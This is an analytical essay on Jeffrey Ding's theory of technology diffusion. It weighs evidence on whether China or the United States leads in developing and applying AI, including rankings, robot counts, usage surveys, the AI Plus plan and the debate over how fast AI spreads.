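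The government created some of the obstacles. It subsidised cloud computing, but its censorship and its rules on storing data inside China made it hard for small firms to reach foreign cloud services. Large state-owned companies hesitated to move their data to outside providers because they worried about security.

### Size, income and old figures

The United States' average rank is also worse for diffusion than for innovation, by 15 places compared with China's 33. Part of each gap probably comes from the choice of indicators. When an indicator counts only the top three universities or firms, a large country has an advantage because it has more candidates. That advantage disappears when an indicator measures the average firm or the share of people using a technology. Large countries will therefore tend to look better at innovation than at diffusion, even if their institutions are no worse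 than those of small countries.

Income may explain much of the rest. Chinese output per person was about 20 percent of the American level in 2024, up from about 5 percent in 2004, according to the Federal Reserve's *An Assessment of China's Innovative Capacity* (2025). Poorer firms can afford less equipment. Yicai Global's *How Innovative Is China?* reports a correlation of nearly 80 percent between income and innovation scores across 43 economies, after excluding oil exporters and a few other special cases. China and India, however, score far above what their incomes would predict. WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2023* (2023) also classes each country as above, at or below expectations for its level of development.

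About 50 of the 131 economies in the 2020 index were high-income, so an average diffusion rank of 47 is respectable for a middle-income country. The comparison is rough, because an average of ranks is not the same as an overall rank, but it suggests that China's deficit comes more from unusual strength in innovation than from unusual weakness in diffusion. Most middle-income countries wouldn't show the same gap, because they would rank low on both. India might show it, and repeating Ding's calculation for India would help separate the effects of size and income from anything peculiar to China.

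The best evidence that China differs from its peers is its spending. In 2018 the Chinese government spent a smaller share of national output on education than the governments of Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico and South Africa did, while China's R&D spending was a far larger share than in those countries. Ding suggests that the Chinese government favours research over broad education, partly because education takes longer to produce results. Comparing only middle-income countries removes much of the effect of income. But spending is only an input, and South Africa's firms are not leaders in digital technology even though its government spends a larger share of output on education.

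Rankings also depend heavily on who compiles them, so an analyst could make China look backward or advanced by choosing between indexes. The 83rd place comes from the International Telecommunication Union, whose index relied largely on figures such as the share of households with a computer and the number of broadband subscriptions per person, which describe households more than industry. On another index, the Network Readiness Index, China came 23rd of 131 economies and was the only one in the top 25 that was not high-income, according to the South China Morning Post's *As global digital divide grows, China shows how to achieve more with less*. That index also counts scientific publications and AI talent, so it mixes innovation with diffusion and isn't a clean alternative.

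A single national rank also hides large regional differences. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute reports that AI deployment in China is concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai. Suppose that a quarter of China's people live in regions where 80 percent of firms use a technology, and the rest live where 25 percent do. If firms are spread evenly across the population, the national average is about 39 percent, which would rank poorly. But the advanced regions would contain some 350 million people, more than the United States. The 39 percent figure is the right one for average productivity, but it would badly underestimate the size of the modern economy China could draw on.

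All these figures date from 2017 to 2021, and some were soon out of date. Ding listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt, but the International Federation of Robotics reported that in 2021 Chinese factories had more robots per worker than American ones. His 2024 essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute still used the digital ranking from 2017.

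The age of the data is a particular problem because the theory concerns relative growth, which depends on both the level of use and how fast it is rising. Only 5 percent of small and medium-sized Chinese firms used cloud hosting in 2013. The 2018 figure was less than half the American one, but it covered a different range of firms from the 2013 figure, so the two can't be used to calculate a growth rate. A country can have low use because its firms resist new technology or because they started late and are catching up, and the second would be good news for China. Ding himself mentions the "advantages of backwardness", the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron's idea that latecomers sometimes adopt technology faster than pioneers.

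Productivity growth gives some idea of how quickly technology spreads. Ding cites estimates that China's total factor productivity grew by 2.8 percent a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis and by 0.7 percent a year in the decade after it. By another estimate, it shrank by 0.5 percent a year between 2010 and 2017. The slowdown is consistent with Chinese firms failing to adopt new technology, but Ding also blames inefficient infrastructure spending, and productivity growth slowed in most other countries too.

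In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, David Kang points out that, according to Ding's own book, productivity gains accounted for 78 percent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007. To manage this for three decades, China must have been good at absorbing foreign technology. China may have found it easier to copy basic industrial methods than to use advanced software, but it had no lasting inability to spread technology.

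Kang also argues that China could catch up despite a large diffusion deficit. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so it needs only a quarter of the output per person to have an equally large economy. Ding replies, as in the case of Japan, that efficiency counts as well as size, and adds that China's output is only about 65 percent of America's. That figure uses market exchange rates. Adjusted for local prices, China's economy has been larger than America's since the mid-2010s, according to the World Bank. A diffusion deficit is therefore a better reason to doubt that China will become as efficient as the United States than to doubt that its economy will become larger.

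### One researcher per university

Ding's most direct evidence about AI skills is his count of universities. He counts a university if at least one of its researchers has published at a leading AI conference. He wanted to correct for quality, because Allison and Schmidt had simply counted computer science graduates. By his measure, America has one qualifying university for every 2 million people and China has one for every 49 million.

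Whether a university has at least one published researcher is a strange measure of a broad skill base. A college that trained 2,000 competent programmers a year would not count if none of its staff had published at these conferences, while a small institute with one successful professor would. Ordinary engineers play the main role in Ding's theory, but his indicator here measures elite research. His data come from CSRankings, a website that relies partly on volunteers to list academics, so they may also omit some Chinese departments.

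Ding cites better evidence in a footnote. Prashant Loyalka and colleagues gave the same computer science test to final-year students in China, India, Russia and the United States, and reported the results in 2019. The Americans scored on average roughly 0.8 standard deviations higher than the students in each of the other countries. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in each country, about 21 percent of Chinese students did better than the average American.

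But China's larger number of graduates makes up for much of this. By Allison and Schmidt's figures, about 39,000 Chinese graduates a year (21 percent of 185,000) would be above the American average, compared with about 32,500 (half of 65,000) in the United States. China would, however, have to spread them over an economy with four times as many people. Ding was right that raw counts of graduates exaggerate China's advantage, but the ratio of 29 to 159 makes China look weaker than it is.

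Ding's other evidence on skills is also mixed. Between 2015 and 2019 the United States produced more than twice as many joint academic and industry papers on AI as China did. Such papers suggest that ideas move easily between universities and firms, although few of the firms that would only use AI publish research. China's human resources ministry estimated a shortage of 5 million people with AI skills, but a shortage can result from fast-growing demand as well as poor training. The Chinese government approved an AI degree in 2018 and universities across the country soon offered it, though many lacked the computers and data for practical work. In 2023 Ding accepted that it was too early to judge the results.

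### "Years, not months"

Separately from his argument about diffusion, Ding judged that China was behind at the AI frontier. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) wrote that China "trails years, not months, behind its international competitors" in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They were responding to politicians and executives who opposed regulating American AI companies for fear that China would overtake them.

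They had several reasons. Chinese researchers told them that the country's models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. When the Chinese search company Baidu launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, it showed only recorded examples. Chinese laboratories mostly reproduced and adjusted methods published abroad, and they depended on American chips. Of the Chinese models whose chips could be identified, 17 used chips from the American company Nvidia and three used Chinese ones. Censorship was also a burden, and one Chinese chief executive joked that the country's models weren't allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine might suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests.

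Toner, Xiao and Ding conceded that Chinese AI might yet "turn a corner". Three months later, Ding repeated the judgement to the Senate and said that America's lead should last.

The estimate of two or three years was probably too high even when Ding and his co-authors published it, and later evidence also pointed to a smaller gap. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and in 2024 Ding noted that some Chinese models were beating their strongest Western competitors on certain tests. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, about four months after OpenAI introduced its first model trained to reason at length before answering. In early 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, said that Chinese models might be only "a matter of months" behind (Neowin, *Google AI chief warns China is only months behind Western models*). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded that China had "largely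 caught up" in AI technology over the previous four years.

Ding's forecast that America would stay ahead has been more accurate. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Justin Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 percent. Tang Jie of the Chinese company Zhipu AI warned that the gap might be widening. Executives blamed a shortage of computing power, which Toner, Xiao and Ding had also identified. The shortage kept Chinese companies from taking the lead, although they weren't years behind.

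In 2023 Toner, Xiao and Ding argued that the United States could adopt some AI regulation without giving China the lead, because heavy regulation was slowing Chinese companies. The Carnegie Endowment also rejects the idea that regulation would give China the lead, but for a different reason. It says China caught up while it had the most extensive AI rules in the world. If so, the 2023 article overestimated how much those rules would hold Chinese companies back.

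An error about the frontier concerns China's capacity to innovate, so it doesn't refute the claim of a diffusion deficit. If Chinese models improve while Chinese hospitals and factories use them no more than before, the deficit grows. China's quick recovery also supports one of Ding's main assumptions, that inventors can't keep a general-purpose technology to themselves for long. Toner, Xiao and Ding had compared Chinese laboratories to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, meaning that China would slow down if the leaders did, but the comparison also implies that followers can stay close more easily.

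The error should still reduce confidence in part of the diffusion argument. Ding expected censorship and strict rules to slow both the invention and the adoption of AI. They hindered invention less than he expected, so they may also hinder adoption less. The same reasoning doesn't apply to chip shortages, because a company can have enough hardware to train one good model but not enough to serve millions of users.

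Ding offered little evidence of an "implementation gap" in AI itself. In 2024 he cited the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, which reported that many industrial companies did not really use large models. The models performed poorly on specialised tasks, adapting them was expensive, and buyers had no good way to compare them. Ding accepted that this was not unique to China. He cited a 2024 survey of six countries in which only 7 percent of Americans and 1 percent of Japanese used ChatGPT daily. The survey did not include China, so it could not show whether China was further behind.

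Ding kept this view as Chinese models improved. In a 2025 issue of his newsletter, *ChinAI #321*, he described China's adoption of DeepSeek's models as "shallow, narrow, and slow". In the October 2025 roundtable, he still thought the United States was well placed to win at AI diffusion.

Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, are also sceptical, but they blame a cycle of weak demand, excess capacity and falling prices. A manufacturer that can't sell what it already makes has little reason to pay for software that would help it make more. If they are right, better training for engineers would do little to speed up diffusion in China until demand recovered.

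## The claim that China now leads in applying AI

Some analysts accept that diffusion decides economic leadership and conclude that China is winning. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, has asked whether the United States is "racing toward the wrong finish line" while China makes AI a standard part of its industry. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, and Kevin Frazier, an editor at *Lawfare*, want America to follow China's approach more closely. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, by Richard Gray and Michael H. Gary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, collects these views. If these analysts are right, Ding's theory of history may be sound, but his judgement of China is out of date.

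China's leaders also seem to accept much of the theory. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that these leaders want a general-purpose technology that will raise output across many industries and services, and that they are not trying to build AGI.

### What the AI Plus plan promises

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. The plan names six areas in which AI should spread: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It calls for AI to be broadly and deeply integrated with all six by 2027, and for the "penetration rate" of "new-generation intelligent terminals, intelligent agents and other applications" to exceed 70 percent by then and 90 percent by 2030.

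The text never specifies what these percentages are a share of, so it doesn't support the English summaries that often present them as the share of the economy, or of companies, that will use AI. An intelligent terminal is a device with AI built in, such as a phone, a pair of glasses or a car, and an agent is a program that carries out tasks for its user. If officials count the people who own an intelligent terminal, China could meet much of the target as people replace their old phones, even if factories kept working exactly as before.

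The AI Plus plan is now part of China's main economic programme. In October 2025 the Communist Party's leaders issued recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. They called for China to fully implement AI Plus and seize the "commanding heights" of AI applications in industry. The legislature approved the Five-Year Plan in March 2026. Provinces and cities write their own five-year plans, which soon adopt national priorities.

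Local governments also supply much of the money. *The AI Race Goes Global*, from the HBS AI Institute, summarises work by Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire, who call China an "investor-state" because it buys shares in companies through more than 2,000 state-backed funds. The city of Liuzhou, for example, invested 200 million yuan in the robot maker UBTECH to bring its humanoid robots into the local car industry. UBTECH's Liuzhou plant reportedly finished its first Walker S2 robot in June 2025 and its thousandth that December.

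This is fast, but it shows how quickly a city can create a manufacturer. Diffusion theory is about how widely car plants use the robots, and a thousand robots are very few for an industry that employs millions of people. Chen and Rithmire also say that 1,177 generative AI services had registered with China's internet regulator by early 2026, but registration only shows that a company may offer a service, not how many people use it.

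### Factory robots and cheap models

Robots are the most impressive evidence for the claim that China leads. In 2024, Chinese factories had 2,027,200 robots in operation and American factories had 393,700, according to CSIS. China also installed 54 percent of the world's new robots that year, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as cited in China Innovation Watch's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*.

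China has about five times as many robots as the United States, but that lead is less impressive because it also has about eight times as many factory workers. China's economic census counts roughly 100 million people in manufacturing, while the United States has about 13 million. That gives around 200 robots per 10,000 workers in China and 300 in the United States. The International Federation of Robotics put China ahead per worker in 2021, but it used a much smaller figure for China's manufacturing workforce.

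Most of these robots also use little AI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2026). A traditional welding arm repeats a path that a technician has programmed. The foundation expects robots to use much more AI soon, and a plant that already has robots and people who can maintain them would probably adapt more easily. The report also calls China a secondary player in making industrial robots, behind Japanese and European firms. A leading-sector theorist would consider this a weakness, but in diffusion theory a country can gain a great deal from foreign-designed machines.

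China's other strength is price. Most of its best models are open-weight, so anyone can download, run and adapt them. RAND, an American research organisation, compared prices in *AI Development in the United States and China* (August 2026), which Liu Yiyang (2026) translated and condensed for a Chinese magazine. The leading Chinese models cost about $1 to $2 per million tokens (the words or parts of words that a model processes). On many programming tasks, they performed nearly as well as American models at a quarter or a fifth of the price.

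In *Two Loops*, a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) argues that free Chinese models attract developers, whose improvements attract more developers. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Luong also argues that using these cheap models in Chinese factories, warehouses and robots strengthens the industries China already dominates and gives it experience that its rivals lack.

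Open models can't by themselves put China ahead in adoption, because an American manufacturer can download the same files. The argument therefore depends on what Chinese companies do with the models. China's very large manufacturing sector gives it more places to use AI if the technology turns out to be most valuable in making physical goods, but the United States has the more suitable economy if the main value is in offices, hospitals and laboratories.

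American companies have taken up Chinese models. AP (2026) described their spread in the United States in July, and in November a report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found them in wide use across the economy, though often hard to trace. On OpenRouter, which gives programmers access to many different models, Chinese models rose from almost nothing in late 2024 to about the same share as American ones in April 2026. But OpenRouter attracts customers who care about cost, and by RAND's broader measure of web traffic, Chinese models had only about 13 percent of worldwide use. In diffusion theory, such use adds to the power of the country where it happens. Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service, so if Qwen makes Airbnb more efficient, American productivity rises. China may earn fees, learn from its users and gain influence over companies that come to depend on it, but these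 are benefits of leading an industry rather than of applying AI.

### How many people use AI

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which produces the country's official internet statistics, reported 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, up from 249 million a year earlier. The 2025 total was 42.8 percent of the population. The agency surveys residents aged six and over, and its total includes people who use a chatbot only occasionally.

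Microsoft's AI Economy Institute reached a very different result in November 2025, estimating that 15.4 percent of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26.3 percent in the United States. Microsoft starts with data from its own products, then adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices.

CSIS calculates that Microsoft's percentages amount to about 150 million people in China and 58 million in the United States. The Chinese total is a quarter of CNNIC's for almost the same date. CNNIC's survey includes children and pensioners, but they can't account for a difference of 450 million. Microsoft probably misses many Chinese users, because its data cover Windows computers best and people in China often use AI through phone apps from Chinese companies. CNNIC relies on what people report, so someone who has tried a chatbot a few times can count as a user.

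Self-reported AI use is higher than Microsoft's estimates in the United States too. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, cites a survey in which about 41 percent of people used generative AI for work in November 2025. That figure leaves out private use, while CNNIC's covers use of any kind, so comparing them doesn't show which country is ahead. Only Microsoft applied one method to both countries, and its method probably favours the United States.

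Even a reliable count of users would be weak evidence for diffusion theory, because it gives equal weight to a student who asks a chatbot about homework and an engineer who uses one to redesign a pump. China's many users may help its companies improve their products, but the country's productivity depends on what people do with AI at work.

### How many businesses use AI

The U.S. Census Bureau divides a sample of about 1.2 million firms into six groups and asks one group every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share that had done so was between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026. Between 20 and 23 percent expected to be using it within six months.

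The Census Bureau weights its results by firm, so a bakery with five employees counts as much as a carmaker. Large firms use AI more often, so the share of workers whose employers use it is much higher than the share of firms that do. In another survey that Allen cites, senior managers' answers implied that 78 percent of the American labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* put the same questions to nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but that its effects on productivity and employment were still small.

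The available figures for Chinese businesses come mostly from consultancies and software companies. In 2024 the software company SAS and the research firm Coleman Parkes surveyed 1,600 decision-makers worldwide and found that 83 percent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65 percent of American ones. Reports that China leads in applying AI often cite this result. But according to the breakdown reported by NBC Connecticut, China's lead came entirely from organisations running initial experiments, which made up 64 percent in China and 41 percent in the United States. More American organisations had fully implemented the technology, at 24 percent compared with 19 percent in China.

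The consultancy McKinsey found almost no difference in 2025, though it grouped China with its neighbours and the United States with Canada. The table lists the main figures, latest first.

| Who used AI | Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses, official survey | December 2025 – May 2026 | – | 17–20% |
| All people, CNNIC | December 2025 | 42.8% | – |
| Working-age people, Microsoft | November 2025 | 15.4% | 26.3% |
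| Organisations, McKinsey | March 2025 | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Organisations using or testing generative AI, SAS | 2024 | 83% | 65% |
| Organisations that had fully implemented it, SAS | 2024 | 19% | 24% |

The 83 percent figure for China is not comparable with the 17 to 20 percent figure for the United States, because SAS surveyed decision-makers in sectors such as banking and insurance, while the Census Bureau covers small firms in nearly every trade. Comparing the two could make China's businesses look four times as advanced as America's.

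### Intensive use in production

Productivity depends on how much work AI changes, as well as on how many firms have it. A rough formula is:

gain in output = share of the economy adopting × share of work affected × gain in that work

Suppose AI makes the work it is used for 20 percent more productive. In one country, firms producing 80 percent of output adopt it but use it for 5 percent of their work, so total output rises 0.8 percent (0.8 × 0.05 × 0.2). In another, firms producing 20 percent of output use it for 30 percent of their work, so total output rises 1.2 percent. The second country benefits more although its adoption rate is a quarter as high. The example illustrates Comin and Mestieri's distinction between adopting a technology and using it intensively.

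Estimates of AI adoption in American manufacturing depend heavily on the survey questions. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8 percent of plants had some form of AI in 2021, based on a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 establishments. Adoption was far lower after accounting for intensity of use. *AI Adoption in U.S. Manufacturing Has Quadrupled* (2026) reports that only 13 percent of facilities had adopted AI by 2026, a figure the software company Digit calculated from the bureau's fortnightly survey. American factories are unlikely to have abandoned AI in between. The 2021 survey was designed to detect AI in industrial equipment, which a manager answering a short general question may not think to mention. The bureau also broadened the fortnightly survey's question in late 2025, from AI used to produce goods or services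 to AI used in any part of the business, so some of the fourfold rise Digit reports may come from the new wording.

According to CNNIC figures reported by China Innovation Watch, 33 percent of Chinese companies' AI deployment is in research and design, 32 percent in management and 24 percent in production. The newsletter argues that China's industrial companies are moving from trials to production considerably faster than companies elsewhere. It bases this on a survey of Chinese industrial firms and McKinsey's worldwide survey of all kinds of organisations, which it acknowledges are not cleanly comparable.

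Chinese executives report modest results from AI. Accenture surveyed more than 160 Chinese firms in 2025, and China Daily (2025) reported that 53 percent used AI to connect several business processes, 11 percentage points above the world average. Only 9 percent had achieved significant improvements in productivity, revenue and profit. In September 2026, Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms' Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* described a survey of 205 executives, many of whom could not work out their projects' returns. The *Deloitte-HKU AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) found uneven results among just over 100 executives in mainland China and Hong Kong, 44 percent of whom worked for firms with more than 5,000 employees. Such firms can afford specialists, so results at ordinary Chinese companies may well be worse.

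One large international survey does put Chinese companies first in "AI fitness", which combines how a company uses AI with foundations such as its technology and staff. The accounting and consulting firm PwC assessed 1,217 enterprises in 25 industries, according to the state-run site China.org.cn (*Chinese firms lead globally in AI fitness, PwC report says*, 2026). AI fitness could be a good guide to future gains, but PwC sells advice on AI, and the companies that took part were probably more interested in AI than most.

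Disappointing returns count against the claim that China has already turned wide use of AI into a productivity lead. They don't prove that China is behind, because American executives also report small effects, and the productivity J-curve predicts disappointing early results wherever firms are still reorganising.

### What 1,181 AI developers can and cannot show

People now often cite the RAND report as evidence that China leads in applying AI to the physical world. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, reprints its opening, where RAND's researchers complain that most claims about the two countries' AI industries are based on a few famous companies and government plans. They wanted data on the rest of the industry.

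The researchers gathered 26,629 candidates from career records, scientific papers, patents and rankings of AI companies. They kept only for-profit companies that develop AI themselves, 743 in the United States and 438 in China, and excluded those that only use AI or install other companies' systems. The report therefore describes the makers of AI and does not measure adoption. An AI model searched the web for information about each company. The researchers checked 25 companies by hand and dropped the variables on which people and the model often disagreed.

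These are some of the differences it found:

| Share of AI developers | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Work on manufacturing | 30% | 15% |
| Work on transport | 26% | 15% |
| Work on health care and life sciences | 17% | 28% |
| Sell only software | 26% | 61% |
| Belong to a diversified group | 56.6% | 28.8% |

The percentages make China's lead in manufacturing look larger than it is. Thirty percent of the 438 Chinese companies is about 131, and 15 percent of the 743 American companies is about 111. In transport, the numbers are 114 and 111. China has about as many developers in these fields as the United States, and fewer in most others. The true Chinese numbers may be higher, because RAND found less public information about Chinese companies and treats its counts of them as minimums. Humanoid robots are a clearer Chinese specialty. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business site, reports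 that 12 percent of the Chinese companies and 2 percent of the American ones work on them, or roughly 53 and 15 companies.

Belonging to a larger corporate group could help Chinese developers spread AI. A developer owned by a power company or a carmaker already has a customer, knows that customer's equipment and can test ideas on real production lines. About 16 percent of the Chinese developers worked mainly for their own parent companies, compared with 10 percent in America. But a system built for one carmaker doesn't automatically reach its competitors, let alone other industries, so this kind of ownership may encourage intensive use inside large groups more than use across the economy.

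### Chorzempa's three races and Ding's view

Martin Chorzempa, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, divides the competition into three races: for the most capable models, for diffusion at home and for diffusion abroad. In the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), a podcast recorded in October, he discussed why China may not be as far ahead in adoption as many people assume. Separating the races is useful because people often treat success in one as success in another. Downloads of Qwen in California, for example, are diffusion abroad, but commentators cite them as proof that China is good at using AI.

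Chorzempa had earlier studied Chinese payment apps, which spread to hundreds of millions of people before regulators cracked down on the companies behind them. Ding had already treated these apps as an exception, because Chinese businesses adopted digital services much more slowly than consumers did.

Chinese businesses have also long been reluctant to pay for software. Many prefer to build their own systems or rely on cheap labour, and CSIS still describes China's use of cloud computing as relatively low. Only 26 percent of the Chinese developers in RAND's data sold software alone, which is consistent with a weak market. Developers whose customers won't pay for software have good reason to sell robots or work for a parent company instead. Weak demand may also help explain why Chinese models are so cheap. Low prices should encourage adoption, but they leave suppliers with less money for engineers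 to adapt models to each customer's needs. China's shortage of computing power is a further constraint. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts American capacity at roughly seven times China's.

Ding has not joined the analysts who think China is winning. Two months after DeepSeek released R1, the podcaster Kaiser Kuo asked him about it in *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* (Kuo, 2025). Ding restated his theory as connecting a country's Silicon Valleys with places like Iowa City, where he grew up. That December, in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), he still argued that implementation mattered more than innovation.

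Over 2025 he moved from old international rankings and a count of universities to evidence of what Chinese organisations were doing with DeepSeek's models. He called their adoption shallow, narrow and slow. This evidence is much closer to what his theory is about, but his judgement covers the first months after a release, when adoption of almost any technology would be shallow. Chorzempa was still citing that judgement in October 2026, after a year in which CNNIC's count of users had more than doubled, so it needs updating before it can settle how China compares now.

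### Adoption by government campaign

In diffusion theory, thousands of firms have to find their own uses for a technology. A government campaign can help with part of this. A city, for example, can break the deadlock between makers and users of a new technology by paying the first customers. When Liuzhou backs UBTECH and introduces it to local car plants, the company can improve its robots in real workplaces, and other buyers benefit from what it learns. The AI Plus plan also calls for AI education at every level of schooling, which is close to what Ding means by skill infrastructure, but most children who start now will reach the workforce after 2030.

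China is also less centralised than the word "campaign" suggests. Hugging Face's *China's AI Policies* describes a central government that coordinates many scattered companies and agencies, while in the United States a few firms control much of the technology. Dozens of cities trying different schemes might find good uses for AI sooner than one ministry could.

But officials with a target tend to pursue whatever counts towards it. A hospital can install a model and report a success whether or not its doctors use the system a month later. Competition gives most Chinese companies, unlike Soviet factories, a reason to drop tools that don't work. Subsidies weaken that pressure, though often only briefly. CSIS reports that 34 percent of supported industries receive help for a single year.

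Electric vehicles are the best precedent for optimism about the spread of AI in China. About 80 percent of the competition for state support in China takes place at the local level, and for electric vehicles that competition led to too many factories and a price war. Carmakers' total profits from electric vehicles fell by a third between 2017 and 2024. But the campaign still spread the technology, despite the waste, because Chinese drivers got cheap electric cars and bought them in enormous numbers. Spreading AI through businesses is harder. Drivers all use cars in much the same way, but a shipyard and an insurance company have to change their work in different ways, and subsidies don't provide the knowledge to do that.

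RAND's results also suggest that the government has limited influence over what companies do. Beijing has promoted alternatives to the transformer, the design behind most large language models, including chips and software that imitate the brain. Yet 27 percent of the Chinese developers used transformers, compared with 28 percent in the United States. RAND could not determine the design for more than half of the companies, so the result is tentative. Huxiu concludes that AI is adopted where an economy most needs it. On this view, China's government can order products and provide places to test them, but Chinese developers concentrate on manufacturing because China has so much of it.

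If that is right, the campaign explains less of China's strength in robotics and its weakness elsewhere, and meeting the targets for 2027 and 2030 would be weak evidence that China had become better at diffusion. Stronger evidence would be companies that keep paying for AI after the subsidies end, in provinces far from Beijing and Shanghai and in industries that no plan had prioritized.

In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Scott Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes two ways the campaign might fail. The first is that the plan could fall short because local governments have little money, duplicate one another's projects or meet unexpected technical problems. In August 2025, days after the plan appeared, an official of China's planning agency similarly warned against disorderly competition and a headlong rush into AI.

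Singer is more worried that China might succeed too quickly. AI could remove office jobs just as record numbers of graduates look for them, and students might find that their field had changed completely by the time they finished a degree. In the month the plan came out, 18.9 percent of Chinese people aged 16 to 24 who were not in education were already unemployed. The plan asks for assessments of the risks to employment. Researchers at MERICS, a German institute that studies China, also expect AI in robots to strain the Communist Party's bargain with the public, in which people trade political obedience for rising prosperity.

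Singer's warning is a forecast, and AI could also create jobs that nobody has thought of. Even so, the warning identifies a political limit on diffusion that the adoption targets leave out. A government that fears unrest may tell state companies to keep their staff after installing AI. The companies would then count as adopters, but their productivity would hardly rise because they would be paying for both the technology and the workers it was meant to replace.

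## Whether AI spreads faster than earlier technologies

In Ding's historical cases, general-purpose technologies took decades to raise productivity, so a country lost little by starting two or three years late. But Comin and Mestieri found that countries now adopt new technologies much sooner than they once did. If AI changed how most firms work within five years, a three-year head start would cover much of the period in which one country can pull ahead of another.

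### Reasons to expect faster diffusion

Factories could electrify only after someone had built power stations, laid cables and redesigned the machines. AI is software delivered over existing networks to devices people already have, so a company that improves its model can offer the new version to hundreds of millions of users on the same day.

Businesses also need little new equipment. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed executives at American firms for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026). According to an account of the survey that the Japanese research institute RIETI published, most firms using AI rent it from outside suppliers and add little capital of their own. A few technology companies buy the machines for everyone else. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman puts American spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a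 year, or 2.5 percent of national output.

People can start using AI with very little training because they can ask a chatbot for what they want in ordinary words. In the 1980s, an office worker who wanted a new kind of report from a computer system often had to ask a programmer for it. Allen reports that the share of American firms using AI grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025.

Agents could matter more than cheap access or plain language, because they might do part of the work of spreading AI. Before an insurance company can use a model to handle claims, someone has to connect it to old databases, clean up the records, test the results and keep the system running. Ding's "tweakers" and "implementers" do this work, and an agent that could read unfamiliar software, then write and test the code to connect it, would make their skills less scarce.

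A hypothetical example illustrates how this would affect the value of skill infrastructure. Suppose a country has a million firms, and each needs 1,000 hours of engineering to use AI well. With 100,000 suitable engineers working 1,600 hours a year, the country needs a little over six years to reach every firm. A rival with as many firms but only 25,000 engineers needs 25 years. If agents take over 80 percent of the work, these times fall to 15 months and five years. The country with more engineers is still four times as fast, but its lead has shrunk from almost 19 years to less than four. If agents did all the work, the number of engineers would make no difference.

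Access to good agents and the computing power to run them would then predict adoption speed better than Ding's counts of universities and graduates. The change would also strengthen the case for racing if one country could withhold the best agents and its rivals had none nearly as good.

### The case for decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, however quickly the models improve. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

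The essay divides AI's development and spread into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model does little to speed up the later ones. The essay's diagram of these stages cites Ding's 2024 book, so the essay applies his view of diffusion to AI and isn't independent support for it.

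Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, use air traffic control to show that diffusion can stall at a late stage. The system still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the cost of keeping it is obvious. They also find that AI often speeds up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation and other outside constraints hold up the rest. In law, competition can cancel the benefit. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write twice as many documents, the case may not end any sooner.

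Their main objection to claims of rapid adoption is that "deployment is not diffusion". A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, which is too short a time for anyone to have reorganised their work. Growth then slowed, and a year later ChatGPT apparently had only about 200 million users. In surveys, most American doctors use AI, but this includes transcribing dictated notes. The share asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

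One of their examples also supports the other side. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users chose one on a given day. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI made ChatGPT pick the model automatically. People's habits had seemed likely to slow adoption, but a product change removed much of that barrier at once. However, these users didn't have to change how they worked, whereas a hospital or factory would.

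Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is most convincing for institutions that are hard to replace, such as courts and regulators. An ordinary business that refuses to reorganise can lose its customers to a new company without the old procedures. An entrepreneur who wanted to exploit electricity in this way in 1900 had to build a factory, whereas a new software or accounting firm today can rent what it needs.

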